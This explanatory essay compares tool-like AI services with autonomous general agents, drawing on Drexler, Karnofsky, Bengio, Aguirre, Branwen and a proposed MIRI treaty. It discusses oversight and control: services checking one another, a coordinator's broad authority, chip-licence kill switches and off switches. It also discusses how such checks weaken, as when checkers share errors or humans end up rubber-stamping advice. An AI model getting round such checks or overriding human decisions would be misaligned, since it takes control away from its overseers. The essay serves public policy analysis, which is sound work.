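In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argues that AI could come to do every task people can do without any one system doing them all. He calls this Comprehensive AI Services. Each service does a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a machine part. Some services build new ones, so the range of tasks they cover together can keep growing.

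Suppose a hospital wants a program to schedule its operating theatres. Development services would gather the hospital's requirements, propose designs, build and test a program, and later improve it in response to staff complaints. The finished scheduler would not contain these services and couldn't redesign itself. Drexler said at EA Global in 2018 that agents, in this picture, are useful products rather than the centre of the system.

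A service can use broad knowledge to do a single task. A translation program works better with some knowledge of chemistry and history, but its task ends when it has produced the text. Drexler expects training for efficiency to keep such a program on its task, because computing power used for anything else is wasted.

His report came out a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early language model. Since then, companies have tended to build one large model and use it for many purposes. They can still limit each copy to a narrow job, but they do so through instructions and permissions, which are much easier to change than a program's abilities.

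### What the collection would have in common with AGI

A complete set of AI services would have many of the effects people attribute to AGI, because wages, growth and a government's need for clerks depend on how many tasks machines can do, regardless of how many systems share the work. Drexler also warns that services could help criminals, put people out of work and make products more addictive. They could even build a dangerous AGI if someone asked for one, and he sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

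Separate mandates would still limit what a faulty service could do, since a scheduler without access to the hospital's bank account can't take money from it. Separate memories would keep a patient's records away from a service that sets insurance prices. With separate owners, the hospital could replace one supplier and keep the others.

Separation also allows one service to check another. Suppose a service that designs bridges makes a dangerous mistake in one design out of 100, and a checking service misses 5% of such mistakes. If the two services' errors are independent, one dangerous design in 2,000 gets through. If the checker cannot detect half of the design service's mistakes and misses 5% of the rest, about one in 190 gets through. Drexler relies on developers to build systems that differ enough to catch each other's errors, but Kim and colleagues found that even models from different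 companies share many mistakes.

Few customers would want to manage 40 services, so Drexler includes one that coordinates the others behind a single interface. If that coordinator could use the banking, legal and hiring services as it liked, it would have the broad authority of a general agent. The arrangement's safety therefore depends more on what people let the coordinator do than on how narrow each service is.

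Drexler thinks people will still make the important decisions. Fast-moving work such as missile defence may force them to let machines act alone, but strategy leaves time to think, and a system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options for people to choose from. Aguirre is less hopeful. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, he imagines a chief executive whose rivals use AGI to decide faster. Her own system's advice is so consistently good that her job is eventually reduced to clicking "yes, go ahead".

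The Claude Code data give some support to both Aguirre and Drexler. Users approved nearly all individual requests, as Aguirre might expect, but were much more careful with plans. However, these users could still recognize the system's mistakes, and people may not be able to do that with the advisers Drexler has in mind.

### Broad knowledge without action

Another approach is to build general systems that don't act autonomously. Holden Karnofsky proposed this in 2012, writing that a "tool-AGI" should be "our default picture of how AGI will work", according to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*. His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and shows the driver the best one. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car.

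*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a related system called "Scientist AI". One part would form theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track the uncertainty in their results. A chemist could ask how likely a new drug is to damage the liver and get a probability. The system could also serve as a safeguard on another developer's agent, estimating the chance that a proposed action would do harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

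A Scientist AI might know as much as an AGI. If it were safe, that would suggest autonomy is more dangerous than breadth. But a system without autonomy can still influence what people do. When thousands of drivers follow the routes Google Maps suggests, they can jam a side street. Someone could also turn a question-answering system into an agent with a short program that repeatedly asks it what to do next and carries out the answer.

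### Caps, liability and tiers

Aguirre uses the name "Tool AI" for systems that stay out of the three-way intersection of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow strong systems with one or two of these properties, under rules that get stricter as the properties combine:

| System | Before training | Before use |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | No requirements | No requirements |
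| Strong in one | No requirements | Depends on the risk |
| Strong in two | Register with the national authority | Approved evidence of safety, and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Get approval for a safety and security plan | Guarantee that the risk of major harm stays below a set level, and include an off switch that nobody can remove |
| Above either limit on computation | Prohibited | Prohibited |

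The limits are 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a system. Governments could enforce them partly through the chips. For example, a chip might need its licence renewed after a set number of calculations, so that an authority could stop a model by refusing the renewal.

Aguirre also wants strict liability for systems that are strong in all three properties. Their makers would pay for any harm, even if they had been careful, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. The ordinary rules would apply if a company showed that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. This exemption would give companies a reason to leave out whichever property their customers needed least.

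The rules target AGI, so they would do less about harms that narrow systems have already caused. The German fuel-pricing software acts without approval, but it isn't general and can't match experts outside its one task. It would probably fall into one of the middle tiers, where the main concern is major harm, which might not include slightly higher fuel prices. Aguirre would let especially risky uses trigger more scrutiny, as with an expert virology system, but ordinary competition and welfare law would still have to deal with most narrow programs.

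He also concedes that strengthening one property tends to strengthen the others. He favours combining several tools into a larger, highly general and highly capable system, provided that people can follow and control what it does. A regulator would then have to judge the combined system, because it could fail to qualify as a tool even if each of its parts did.

The limits on computation would also weaken with time. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition falls by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable models, a system that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take about 10²⁵ in five years, so governments would have to keep lowering the limits.

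### Why tools tend to become agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push people away from tools. Suppose a job takes ten minutes, one of which a person spends checking the result. A faster AI can make the job at most ten times as fast, and near that limit the person's check takes up nearly all of the remaining time. A company therefore gains more from removing the person as the AI improves.

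Branwen adds that systems which act also learn better. A program looking for a material's melting point between 0 and 1,000 degrees may need around a thousand measurements at random temperatures to find it to within about a degree. If the program can choose each temperature, it can halve the range every time and finish in about ten. AlphaGo reached a professional level at Go by predicting moves from human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself. An agent can also choose to do nothing, so with enough experience it should never do worse than a tool.

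Choosing what to measure is very different from having power over people. A company can let a system pick its own training examples and then sell a fixed program that only answers questions. Drexler separates development from use in this way. Language models also acquired most of their knowledge by predicting text people had already written, though companies have since added a great deal of trial-and-error training.

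The claim that an agent never does worse than a tool is also only about task performance. An agent that can move money can lose it, and if its owner has to pay for the damage, a tool may be the better purchase. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

So far, the market has moved in the direction Branwen predicted. Companies are making their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence. Users of Claude Code also gave it more freedom as they gained experience. A society that wanted only tools would probably need laws like those Aguirre proposes, because customers seem unlikely to insist on tools.

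### Mathematics, proteins and weather

How much people would lose without general systems depends on the field. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, two specialized systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and one solution took three days. A year later, general reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They worked from the problems in English and finished within the contest's time limit.

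General models have since moved on to research mathematics, as OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem shows. This doesn't prove that breadth made them better at it. Both companies had trained their models heavily on mathematical reasoning, and the later systems had the benefit of another year of progress. Even in 2024, narrow and general systems were not fully separate, because AlphaProof had learned partly from problems that a general language model translated for it.

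General systems have not replaced specialized models for predicting protein structures and the weather. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and to possible drugs. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own AI model daily alongside its traditional forecast. These models learn from laboratory measurements and decades of weather records, and training them on general text as well would probably not help much. A general agent can run AlphaFold for a biologist, but it relies on AlphaFold for the prediction.

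Narrow tools can also take little computation to train. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that GPT-4 did. A tools-only policy would therefore mean losing little in fields with a clear question and plenty of data, but more in work that mixes reading, reasoning and planning, such as preparing a legal case or running a research project.

### Whether an inspector could recognize a narrow system

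A ban on more general AI needs a way to exempt narrow AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing general models, so the treaty would not return the world to narrow AI. But nobody could train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

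The treaty would also restrict research that makes general models more capable, with exemptions for safe AI built for a particular use, such as self-driving cars. Some cases would be easy for an inspector to judge. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and AlphaFold around 2 × 10²⁰, so AlphaFold wouldn't need approval. A weather model might be larger, but an inspector could see that it takes in measurements and produces forecasts.

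Self-driving cars are harder to classify, although the treaty uses them as its example. Aguirre points out that driving safely takes a lot of general knowledge about the world. A developer might therefore start with a general model of language and images and train it to drive, and an inspector would have to decide whether the result was still general. A coding model, by contrast, may work in only one field, but that field includes writing better AI, which the treaty is meant to prevent.

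For the medium-sized training runs it allows, the treaty would have inspectors check that a developer used only approved methods, perhaps from a list. This is easier than measuring the breadth of a model's abilities, but it could delay a harmless medical model that needed a new method.

The exemption is most likely to fail in research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under the 10²⁴ limit in a little over four years. They therefore want to restrict research as well as computation. But a better training method developed for weather forecasting might also improve a language model, and an inspector who looked only at the project's purpose would allow it.

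### Who would bear the cost

AI companies and their investors would lose a lot of expected profit. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead. They also admit that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, though they think a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny. Many workers would benefit because fewer jobs would disappear entirely.

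People with unusual needs would bear some of the losses. If a narrow tool costs $1 million to build and 500 people need it, each would have to pay $2,000. A general system can serve them at little extra cost, because millions of other customers have already paid for its development. Speakers of small languages and patients with rare diseases might therefore wait a long time for tools of their own, unless governments or charities paid.

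Delaying AGI would do the most serious harm to people who are already ill. Aguirre acknowledges that cures would take longer, but argues that "almost everyone" will still enjoy the benefits if humanity waits until AGI is safe. That is true of a short delay. But about 60 million people die every year, so many would die before the end of the decades-long halt that Scher and colleagues want to be ready for.

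Suppose a tools-only policy delayed AGI by 20 years, and AGI would have prevented 1% of deaths in that time. The delay would lead to 12 million additional deaths, equal to 0.15% of the roughly 8 billion people alive today. Counting only those people, the policy would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.15 percentage points. If AGI would have prevented half of all deaths, the policy would have to lower that chance by more than 7.5 points.

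Scher and colleagues assume a 10% chance of extinction, so even in the second case the delay would be worthwhile if it removed more than three quarters of the danger. Someone who puts the chance at 1% would accept the delay in the first case but not in the second. The calculation leaves out the lives that better narrow tools would save during the delay, so it overstates the harm of waiting. It also treats all lives alike, although a government could compensate investors for a delay but not patients who died before it ended.
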